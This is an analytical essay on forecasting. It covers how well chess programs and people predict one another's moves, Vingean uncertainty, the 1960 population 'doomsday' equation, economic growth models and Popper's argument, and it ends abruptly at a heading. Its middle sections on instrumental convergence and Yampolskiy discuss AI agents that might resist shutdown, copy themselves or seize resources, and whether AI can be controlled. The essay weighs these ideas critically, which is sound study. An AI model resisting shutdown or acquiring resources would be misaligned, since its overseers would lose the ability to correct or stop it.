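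The argument leaves open how many of the moves a weaker player can predict, and whether anyone can predict who will win.

### How often a guess is right

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often chess programs choose the same move as people. They took games from Lichess, a chess website where the average rating was 1525, and sorted them by the players' ratings into nine groups, from 1100 to 1900. They drew 10,000 games from each group and dropped the opening moves, which many players memorize, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left. This left roughly 500,000 positions per group.

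Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches through possible continuations, matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time, depending on how far ahead it looked and whose moves it was matching. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, reached 46%. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine networks, called Maia, on 12 million human games each to predict human moves instead of to win. The best of these reached 52.9%. When Maia also searched ahead, as engines do to play well, its predictions got worse.

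These figures also measure how well people predict engines. If Stockfish picks the human's move in 41% of positions, a human who guesses that Stockfish will play his own move is right in the same 41%. A position has roughly 30 legal moves, so a random guess would be right only about 3% of the time. Players rated 1900, who are good amateurs, can therefore predict many of a far stronger engine's moves. Some of these predictions are easy because many positions have only one good move, such as recapturing a piece, and every program did better in those positions.

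Predicting a whole game is much harder. If each guess has a 41% chance of being right and the guesses are independent, the chance of getting 40 in a row right is about 3 in 10 million billion.

Later programs predict human moves somewhat better. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings into account. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of human moves on a set of 884,049 positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. The studies used different games, so small differences between their scores mean little.

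| Program making the guess | Whose move | Right | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, looking 15 half-moves ahead | Humans rated 1900 | 41.1% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
| Leela, strongest version in the study | Humans rated 1900 | 46.0% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
| Maia, 1900 network | Humans rated 1900 | 52.9% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
| Maia-2 | Humans, average of three skill groups | 53.25% | Tang and colleagues |
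| Maia-3 | Humans of all levels, fast games | 57.1% | Monroe and colleagues |
| Leela, strongest version in the study | Stockfish, 15 half-moves ahead | 47% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
| Maia, 1900 network | Leela, strongest version in the study | 63% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |

The surprising results are in the last two rows. Leela and Stockfish are both very strong, but they choose the same move in fewer than half of all positions. A network that imitates 1900-rated amateurs matches Leela's move more often than Stockfish does, so strength alone doesn't explain why an engine is hard to predict. Monroe and colleagues note that no program could always match Leela's moves, partly because Leela's choices during training involve chance and partly because many positions have several best moves. A player can therefore fail to predict the engine's move and still play one that is equally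 good.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) comes close to directly testing the argument about Deep Blue. The researchers used Stockfish 16 to make about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning, one for each legal move in the positions from 10 million games. They trained a neural network to predict these estimates, then had it play the move it predicted Stockfish would rate highest, without searching ahead. In a tournament between programs, the network earned a rating of 2299, while the version of Stockfish it had learned from earned 2711. Against people on Lichess, the network reached 2895, which is grandmaster level. An imperfect predictor of a superhuman player can therefore play better than nearly everyone and still be much weaker than the player it predicts.

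### RandomBlue

People can be confident of a chess game's result even when they cannot predict the moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines its title term as being less sure of what a very capable agent will do but more sure of the final outcome, and illustrates it with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn, a spectator assigns a probability to every legal move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

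A made-up game shows how this can happen. Suppose that on each of ten turns there are two moves to consider, a queen move and a rook move, and only one of them keeps a winning position. The spectator can't tell which one it is and gives each a 50% chance. Deep Blue works out the right move every time and wins. To win, RandomBlue has to guess right all ten times, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

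The spectator doesn't know which move Deep Blue will play or which move wins. The two are connected, because if the queen move wins, Deep Blue will play it. RandomBlue's choice doesn't depend on which move wins. The 50% probability the spectator assigns to each move doesn't include this difference, so the spectator can give both players the same move probabilities and still forecast very different results.

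This is possible only because the spectator can't work out the position. The board and the rules determine the winning move, so a reasoner who could compute all the consequences of what it knew, an ability philosophers call logical omniscience, would give that move 100%. RandomBlue, drawing from those probabilities, would then play the same move as Deep Blue. Such a reasoner could also calculate the chance of any complete game by multiplying the probabilities of its moves, then add up the chances of all the games that end in a win. It would have to give two players with the same probabilities for every move the same chance of winning. People can't do this calculation for chess, so they can consistently hold a belief about a player's chance of winning that they didn't derive from the move probabilities.

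Yudkowsky used an earlier version of the example, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue, in a 2008 essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*. He wrote that the random player would sometimes make dreadful moves that Kasparov never would. Commenters replied that he should have given zero probability to any move he was sure Kasparov would never make, and then the random player wouldn't make it either. They were right about such moves, but small errors in the spectator's probabilities can add up over a game. If the spectator gives bad moves a total probability of 2% on each turn, the random player has a 55% chance of making at least one in 40 moves.

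Spectators should also react in opposite ways to surprising moves from the two players. When Deep Blue makes a move the spectator thought unlikely, it has probably found something good that the spectator missed, so its opponent's prospects are worse than they looked. An unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad move that it happened to draw.

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, also from 2008, gives an everyday example. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, because the friend knows the way and wants to get there. A commenter replied that a thermostat is the same, since its owner can predict the room temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, someone pointed out that nobody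 can predict a coin toss either, yet about half of a thousand tosses will be heads.

The coin is different because anyone who knows that each toss has a 50% chance of heads can calculate the total, and a random draw from the same probabilities would behave just like the coin. The thermostat is a better objection, because a heater that came on at random, with the same probabilities the owner would have given, would let the room get too hot or too cold. Vingean uncertainty therefore seems to depend on actions that respond to circumstances to reach a goal. Intelligence makes this possible with harder goals, but a simple device can do it too.

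### Forecasting the winner

Chess players have a formula for the forecast of the result. In the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player's expected score in a game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If the ratings are equal, d is 0 and E is 1/2. A player who is 400 points stronger has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and one who is 800 points stronger has 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. At 200 points the formula gives 0.76, close to the 75% that Tang and colleagues quote. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained was 412 points below Stockfish, so Stockfish would expect to score about 0.91 against it.

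The formula uses only past results, so someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can use it to predict the winner as well as a grandmaster can. But it needs past results and a large gap between the players, and neither condition held in 1997. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, a score the formula would predict for an advantage of only about 58 rating points. Kasparov had won the previous year's match 4–2, as a reader of Arbital's *Deep Blue* points out. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997), who taught artificial intelligence, admits that after that earlier match he told his students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans, a prediction that proved wrong within about a year.

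The standard example is a little misleading, because everyone knew that Deep Blue would play to win but not that it would win. People became confident of the result later, as engines improved and became far stronger than human players. To predict when computers would overtake the champion, forecasters needed to know how fast the programs were improving, but they didn't need to predict any moves. Levy (1997) compared two decades of experts' guesses with extrapolations based on the number of positions a program examined per second and on the yearly gain in playing strength.

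### The opponent, the owner and the onlooker

Suppose a person plays an engine rated 800 points higher. The player, the engine's owner and an onlooker can all forecast that the engine will score about 0.99, but they have very different degrees of control over the result.

The opponent can predict defeat but can't prevent it. On most turns, some available moves would keep the game level for longer, but the opponent can't reliably tell which ones. Like the official who doesn't know which policy leads to which result, the opponent has choices that would make a difference but lacks the conditional forecasts needed to use them. The opponent could regain some control by secretly consulting another engine, or could refuse to play.

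The owner of a chess engine can predict that the engine will win, and can also prevent the win by switching it off or limiting how far ahead it looks. Lichess offers eight versions of one engine that differ in how far ahead they look, so that people of most levels have a chance. By choosing a version, the owner can more or less decide who wins without being able to predict the moves.

The onlooker can predict victory too, and can profit from the prediction by betting on it, but has no influence on the game.

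A chess engine's owner stays in control because the engine can only choose legal chess moves, and none of them affects the power switch. It would be a mistake to assume the same of a system that can do things people might do outside the game.

### From the board to the world

The rules of chess are fixed and complete, so a losing player may be amazed by a move but could have found it on the list of legal ones. In most of life there is no such list, and an agent may know facts that others don't and use them in ways they could not have recognised as promising, even if someone had suggested them. Contributors to Arbital call this strong cognitive uncontainability. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes their example of human psychology, where people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. By contrast, chemists understand ordinary reactions well enough to be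 confident that no mind, however clever, could use them to turn lead into gold.

Chess engines also have a known goal, since their programmers chose it. If people don't know an agent's goal, they can predict very little from being sure that it will succeed. Suppose an agent is certain to achieve its goal, which could be any of ten equally likely outcomes. The result then has log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of uncertainty. Making the agent more capable would not reduce this uncertainty, because the agent is already certain to succeed.

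Predicting that a goal will be reached may not be enough, because the side effects are still unknown. A chess player who loses usually doesn't care much which moves led to the loss, but steps towards a goal in the world affect other people, who may care more about those effects than about the goal. The visitor who correctly predicts that the friend will reach the airport may still be very unhappy about how the friend drove. Yampolskiy makes this point about AI when he says that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state and that most of them are unsafe, though he doesn't say how he would count the paths.

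### Predicting agents whose goals are unknown

Some writers think that people can predict part of what a capable agent will do without knowing its goal, because a few means are useful for almost any end. In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, for example, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that unless its designers took special care, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, try to copy itself and try to acquire resources, because each of these would help it win more games. Bostrom later named the idea instrumental convergence. His list of useful means includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

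A spectator at a chess game knows what result the engine will achieve but not which moves it will make. Someone who relies on instrumental convergence instead claims to know something about an agent's early moves without knowing what final result they serve. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. People who found it could guess that something intelligent had designed it to transport energy efficiently, even if they had no idea what the energy was for.

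If Omohundro is right about his robot, its goal lets its owner predict that it will resist being switched off, and the same goal may leave the owner unable to switch it off. Existing chess engines don't resist, because their calculations cover only positions on a board.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and co-authors proved a version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They used a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then choose any of three others. If each of the four states is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is the best choice in three cases out of four. With 99 other states, it is best in 99 cases out of 100. The theorems cover more complicated cases, in which one choice leaves open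 options equivalent to those of another choice, plus others. The best policy then keeps more options open for most possible reward functions, in a sense that the paper makes precise.

The figures depend on what counts as a separate state. If the three states in the small example count as one, because they differ only in ways unlikely to matter for any goal, the 75% falls to 50%. The 2021 theorems also describe agents that choose perfectly. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended them in 2022 to many kinds of imperfect decision-maker, but Turner has since warned against treating his results as evidence of what real training produces.

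The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and make choices that give it more options later. He did not find the other items on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that the tendencies he did find support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

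A real tendency can still be a poor basis for a forecast. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options, of which 999 lead to one final state each and one leads to a choice of two. With random goals, the option that leads to two states is twice as likely as any other to be the best, but its chance is still only about 0.2%. Turner's calculation gives confident predictions when there are few options and one of them, such as shutdown, rules out nearly all outcomes, but much weaker predictions when there are many options and each leaves many outcomes open.

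A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that shutdown is the case people worry about, and that Gallow's third tendency covers it wherever being switched off ends all later choices. The defender can add that nobody will pick an AI's goals at random. Companies want systems that finish long and difficult tasks, and money, computing power and staying switched on often help with those. This reply seems reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend on what developers train systems to do, and they can also train systems to accept shutdown and to leave other people's resources alone. Whether that training works has to be tested by experiment, because it can't be settled by counting possible goals.

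### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to have proved that people can't predict a superintelligence. His proof generalizes the argument about Deep Blue. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

With the limits that apply to Deep Blue, the proof works for a person who must predict every decision exactly and by thought alone. It doesn't rule out being right about 41% of the decisions, or about the result. Yampolskiy accepts this. He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and says that better-than-random statistical prediction may still be possible. He also cites the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some simple computer-generated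 patterns can be predicted coarsely, even though nobody can predict their details without running the program step by step.

He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. The chess data only partly fit this rule. Among the versions of Leela that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared, agreement with the strongest falls steadily, from 62% for the next strongest to 28% for the weakest. But the network that imitates amateurs agrees with the strongest Leela 63% of the time, while Stockfish, a much better player than those amateurs, agrees only 47% of the time. How similarly two engines learned to play may affect their agreement as much as how close they are in ability.

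Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", and he repeats the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) when discussing whether people can control AI. The conclusion needs a further premise, that people can be certain a system is safe only if they can predict its exact actions. Chess engines are a counterexample to that premise. A programmer who restricts an engine to a list of legal moves can be sure that it will never play an illegal one, even without knowing which legal move it will play. Yampolskiy also mentions Rice's theorem, according to which no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. Programmers can still prove things about a particular program that they have designed with the proof in mind.

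Defining the equivalent of an illegal move is much harder for a system that acts in the world, and proving anything about a large neural network is harder still. Those are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon guarantee the safety of a superintelligence, but they don't come from the proof. In the same conclusion, Yampolskiy claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, and that these reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible, but he gives no argument for this there. If it were true, superintelligent agents would be quite predictable in one of the respects that matter most to people.

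## The 1960 equation that put infinite population in November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a formula for the world's population that had a mathematical singularity, meaning that its value became infinite, on Friday, 13 November 2026. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that newspapers around the world discussed the article and that it inspired a series of *Pogo* comic strips.

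### How cooperation leads to infinity

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people may be different because they communicate and form coalitions. In the extreme case, all of humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature, and each additional person makes that player stronger. They therefore assumed that the growth rate per person rises with the number of people, N, as a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to be found from data. Multiplying by N gives the growth of the whole population:

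dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k)

To solve this, divide both sides by N^(1+1/k) and integrate over time. The result is

N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t)

where t₀ comes from the constant of integration. The right side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t₀. The left side can reach zero only if N grows without limit. Rearranging gives the published formula, N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

When k is 1, each doubling of the population takes half the time left. If 64 years remain, the next doubling takes 32 years, the one after that 16, then 8, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years. This is hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth, the rate per person stays constant, so every doubling takes as long as the one before, and the population is finite at every date.

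Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the constants that fitted best: t₀ = 2026.87, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out. The exact day was a joke, since the paper gives t₀ a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

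The table compares the formula's values with rounded United Nations estimates. The figure for 2026 comes from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The last column is the formula's growth rate, k/(t₀ − t).

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
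| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion | infinite |

One day before t₀, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, with 24 square feet of land each.

### What the infinite value shows

A population can't be infinite, so the formula had to fail before t₀. A reader in 1960 could have set an earlier deadline by assuming that births cannot exceed deaths by more than 4% of the world's population a year. The formula's growth rate reaches 4% when t₀ − t is about 25 years, so on that assumption it had to fail by about 2002. In *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev says more generally that hyperbolic growth could not continue in the long run because there are biological limits on how many children women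 can have.

The formula doesn't show what happens to the population once it fails. With k equal to 1, it gives a negative number of people after t₀, which is impossible. The population could level off, fall slowly or collapse, and any of these could follow the same curve up to 1960. The formula also fails in the distant past. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, which the paper acknowledges is far longer than astronomers' estimates of the age of the universe.

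An infinite value also doesn't imply that the future is unpredictable. According to Nautilus, the United Nations expects about 10 billion people in 2100. ConservationBytes' *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026) puts the peak between 11.7 and 12.4 billion, in the late 2060s or 2070s. These forecasts differ by a couple of billion people, but they still rule out most imaginable population sizes. The physicists Alessio Zaccone and Kostya Trachenko revisited the 1960 equation with a model in which the population could crash by 2064. In Gizmodo's *The Global Population Could Crash by 2064, New Model Suggests*, Zaccone says the model illustrates how sensitive populations are to abrupt changes and is not a forecast.

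### When the formula stopped working

For about thirty years the formula did well. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two checks published in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The real population was then larger than the formula predicted. The economist Javier Birchenall writes in "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", a 2026 essay in *Science*, that the formula did better than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

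When the date arrived, UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* summarized an *Ars Technica* article in which two scholars seem to disagree about when the formula failed. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, said it matched reality only until demographics changed, and that population growth was fastest in the early 1960s. MacEachern, a historian, said the real population began to fall behind the formula around 1993.

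The formula assumes that the growth rate keeps rising as the population does. The rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, so the assumption was wrong within a few years of the paper. But the real population started ahead of the curve and grew at least as fast as the formula required until the mid-1970s, and it then took nearly twenty more years to fall behind. Someone who checked only the population in 1987 would have called the forecast a success about two decades after its main assumption had failed.

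Ediev explains that the rapid population growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children. Once few children died, further declines in child deaths could add little to growth. Meanwhile, people began to have fewer children, and by 2026 the world's fertility rate was slightly less than half its 1960 level.

Birchenall faults von Foerster and colleagues for treating a temporary pattern as a universal law, not for their mathematics. As evidence that the pattern was stable, they had calculated that Charlemagne could have used the data of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Birchenall replies that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

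A later fit supports him. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that population growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700, heading for infinity in 2030. Population has departed from that curve in the twenty-first century, and Yakovenko's new formula replaces the infinity with a peak at the same date. If this fit is right, the 1960 formula described about three centuries well, but the 1960 paper wrongly treated them as part of a much longer trend. The new peak is also an extrapolation, and it comes decades before the peak that ConservationBytes expects.

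Birchenall ends by parodying such doomsday extrapolations. He writes that if Japan's natural population decline of 0.77% a year became universal, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. The arithmetic looks loose, since a steady decline at that rate would leave about two million people alive that year. He also warns against reading current progress in AI as the start of endless acceleration.

### The "peoplo-stat"

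According to the paper's subtitle, the population will become infinite if it keeps growing as it has for the past two thousand years. The forecast is conditional, and the authors wanted people to change the condition. They proposed holding the population constant with a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat", by analogy with a thermostat. They thought the population level mattered less than finding a way to keep it constant. Since nobody was trying to shorten lives, the mechanism had to work on births. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

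They were vague about how to do this, listing measures that others had suggested, including legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Time magazine reported that von Foerster, who had three children, considered such taxes comparatively painless. MacEachern notes that some people worried about population at the time wanted better birth control for everyone, while others wanted governments to license childbirth, and that the paper doesn't make clear which kind of measure its authors had in mind.

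The systems scientist Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks Birchenall's criticism misses the joke. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) says von Foerster never expected doomsday in 2026. He wanted to show that a fixed model is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to persuade people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did. The paper clearly supports the second aim, but the first is harder to find in it, because von Foerster and his coauthors claim they can predict doomsday to within about ten years. Von Foerster defended the article without ever admitting to a joke. MacEachern found that he once wrote a withering reply to a critical letter and learned just before publication that the letter was a joke.

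Women now have about 2.2 children on average, which is very close to the 1960 paper's target, but nobody built a peoplo-stat for the world. Ediev says people turned out to have one built in, because they came to want fewer children, and in most countries they now say they want about two.

Some governments did intervene, most drastically China, which limited most couples to one child for over three decades. But policies like this probably don't explain the whole decline. RIKEN's *Universal patterns govern global fertility decline* (2026) describes a study in which Kenji Itao found that fertility in 237 countries and territories fell in mathematically similar ways over 200 years, despite large differences in culture and economic development. This suggests common causes, though policies may still have affected when the decline began in a given country or how fast it went.

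So the outcome came largely from people's choices, but they didn't make those choices together. Each couple had some control over the size of its family, and contraception gave couples more. Hardly any of them were trying to stabilise the world's population, and no government controlled the total.

Ediev's comparison with a thermostat also has a weakness. A thermostat turns the heating back on when a room gets too cold. According to The Free Press, demographers assumed for decades that birth rates would settle at a little over two children per woman, the level at which a population replaces itself, but in many countries they kept falling. Some governments now want more births, and DeGeurin mentions American tax incentives for new families and a proposal to give medals to women with six or more children. If such measures fail, governments will have found that they have little control over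 the birth rate in either direction, even though couples have more control than ever over how many children they have.

### From population to the world economy

The 1960 paper explained accelerating growth by cooperation in general. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a more specific mechanism. More people have more ideas, and one person's idea can help everyone. As long as the food supply limits the population, better technology feeds more people, who then have more ideas. Kremer also looked at regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. When contact resumed thousands of years later, the regions that had started with more people generally had better technology. This evidence doesn't depend on fitting a curve to world population.

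For most of history, total output rose roughly in step with population, so economists could look for the same acceleration in output. Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate on Vinge, describes economic history as a sequence of exponential growth modes. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became nearly 280 times faster with farming, then another 60 times faster with industry. Another change of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

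Hanson's model never reaches infinity, because growth within each mode is exponential. It also includes no mechanism that would force a new mode to appear, and the pattern is based on only two transitions.

In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, added chance to the hyperbolic model. In his version, growth at each moment depends partly on the size of the economy, as in the 1960 equation, and partly on a random disturbance. He fitted the model to some 12,000 years of estimated world output and simulated many possible futures. The simulations reach infinity at different dates, spread over decades, with a median of 2047. Roodman took the result as a sign that growth could speed up enormously, though he did not believe that output would become infinite.

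The model can treat a long slowdown as a run of bad luck, because its disturbances are independent of one another. But the slowdown of the last sixty years may have another cause. The world economy's doubling time stopped shrinking around 1960, at about the same time as the population's growth rate stopped rising. Some writers infer that falling population growth prevented the singularity. Extra wealth used to produce more people, who came up with more ideas, but now it mostly produces higher incomes and machines such as tractors, which don't invent anything. On this view, AI could restore the feedback if it could do research, because money could then buy more researchers directly.

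Recent economic evidence complicates the first half of this argument. In *Aging Populations Need Not Mean Frailer Economies*, Scott describes research with Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Keelan Beirne that compares countries, and local labour markets within the United States. Places with lower fertility had faster growth in income per person, while their total growth was largely unchanged. Scarce labour seems to have encouraged firms to automate. This makes it less obvious that slower population growth must slow the economy. But a country with few children can still use ideas from other countries, so these comparisons could miss the effect of having fewer inventors worldwide.

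### Whether AI could restore the feedback

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the 1960 equation to challenge the claim that self-improving AI will soon become many times more intelligent than people. He sets aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. He points out that models of an intelligence explosion often assume hyperbolic growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad argues that even if such growth began, defenders of the claim would have to show that it would continue through many further doublings, because population growth also looked hyperbolic before it slowed.

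He gives one reason to expect slowing, which is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind them fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, so companies had to spend far more to keep up the pace.

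The best reply is that AI might increase research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Let A be the capability of AI systems and R the research effort spent improving them, and suppose A's proportional growth rate is cR/A^β, where c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If people do the research and R stays the same, growth slows as A rises. If AI systems do the research and R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(1−β). If β is below 1, this is the 1960 equation with 1/k equal to 1 − β. If β equals 1, growth is exponential, and if β is above 1, growth slows down. Evidence that ideas get harder to find shows that β is greater than zero, but not whether it is below 1.

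Thorstad's own figures for chips put β at only about 0.2, because capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research productivity halved a little over four times. If AI research resembles chip research, and better AI increases research effort in proportion, growth would accelerate. But estimates of β for the whole American economy are well above 1, and nobody knows which figure is the better guide. Research effort may also rise more slowly than capability, because research needs experiments, factories and electricity as well as intelligence.

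So Thorstad can still say that the defenders have a lot to prove. They have to show that research effort will keep growing faster than new ideas get harder to find, while capability grows a thousandfold or more, and past growth can't establish that. But growth doesn't have to continue forever to matter. Thorstad says that the acceleration in population will end with "a relatively modest effect on total population", yet by his own figures the population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A similar burst of growth in AI could change a great deal before it slowed down.

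## Technology costs that can be forecast without knowing the inventions

The future might be unforeseeable even without superhuman machines or runaway growth. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that ordinary discovery is enough to make history unpredictable. His target was historicism, by which he meant the view that the social sciences should find laws of historical development and use them to foretell the future. His own summary has five steps:

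1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no science of historical development, comparable to theoretical physics, on which to base such predictions.
5. So historicism aims at something impossible.

The second premise is the key step, as a Mises Wire discussion of the argument points out. Popper defended it by claiming that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. If someone asks a machine on Monday what result it will reach on Friday, the machine has to do all the work that leads to that result, including any work the question adds. By the time it finishes, the answer is no longer a prediction. Popper thought the same was true of a whole society of scientists, because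 there is nobody outside it to do the work sooner.

Philosophers have attacked most of the steps. Peter Urbach concluded in a 1978 paper that none of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. One problem is that step 3 doesn't follow from the premises, because knowledge can strongly influence history and still have little effect on some features of it. For example, a forecast of how many 70-year-olds will be alive in 2050 depends mostly on people who have already been born. The first premise is also a general claim about what drives history, so the argument rests on a weak form of the doctrine Popper was attacking. Mises Wire mentions another objection, that Marx described tendencies and never said they were inevitable.

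Popper accepted part of this. He wrote that his argument rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome, and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. He also accepted that trends exist, but warned that a trend such as population growth can last for thousands of years and then change within a decade. The trend described by the 1960 population equation soon changed in this way.

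Popper's claim about predictors concerns what people will discover. A forecast that solar cells will cost half as much in seven years doesn't describe any particular cell, and thousands of different inventions could make it true, so his argument doesn't rule out such forecasts. Finding out whether they work requires making many of them and measuring the errors.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They started from a generalised form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost changes by a roughly constant percentage each year. If y is the logarithm of the cost, their simplest model is

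y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. The model contains no information about the technology except its past costs. An important invention appears only as a year in which the cost fell more than usual.

Shocks in this model are permanent. If a shortage of silicon makes panels more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. The more common method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and assume that costs will return to that line, which makes long-range forecasts look more reliable than they are.

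To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest cost and add τ times the average change over the last m years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and because they are independent, their squared effect averages K²τ. The forecaster may also have the drift wrong. An average of m changes has an expected squared error of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its squared error by τ². The total is

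expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when τ equals m. With five years of data, a wrong trend is therefore a larger source of expected error than new shocks in forecasts more than five years ahead. The table gives the errors in units of K, and its last two columns convert them into ratios for a technology as volatile as solar panels, where K is about 0.15.

| Years ahead | Squared error, m = 5 | Typical error, m = 5 | Cost typically off by, m = 5 | Cost typically off by, m = 33 |
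|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | a factor of 1.2 | a factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2 | a factor of 1.6 | a factor of 1.4 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | a factor of 4.5 | a factor of 2.3 |

These figures assume that the forecaster knows K. If the forecaster must also estimate K from the same five changes, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K, doubles to 2.4, 20 and 200.

The forecast can still be useful even though its errors keep growing. A simple baseline, predicting that the cost will stay the same, has an expected squared error of K²τ + μ²τ². The trend forecast has a smaller error at every distance if m is greater than (K/μ)². For solar panels, with a drift of about −0.10 a year, three years of data are enough. So in this model there is no prediction horizon like the one in chaotic systems, as long as the true drift never changes.

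### Six thousand forecasts of the past

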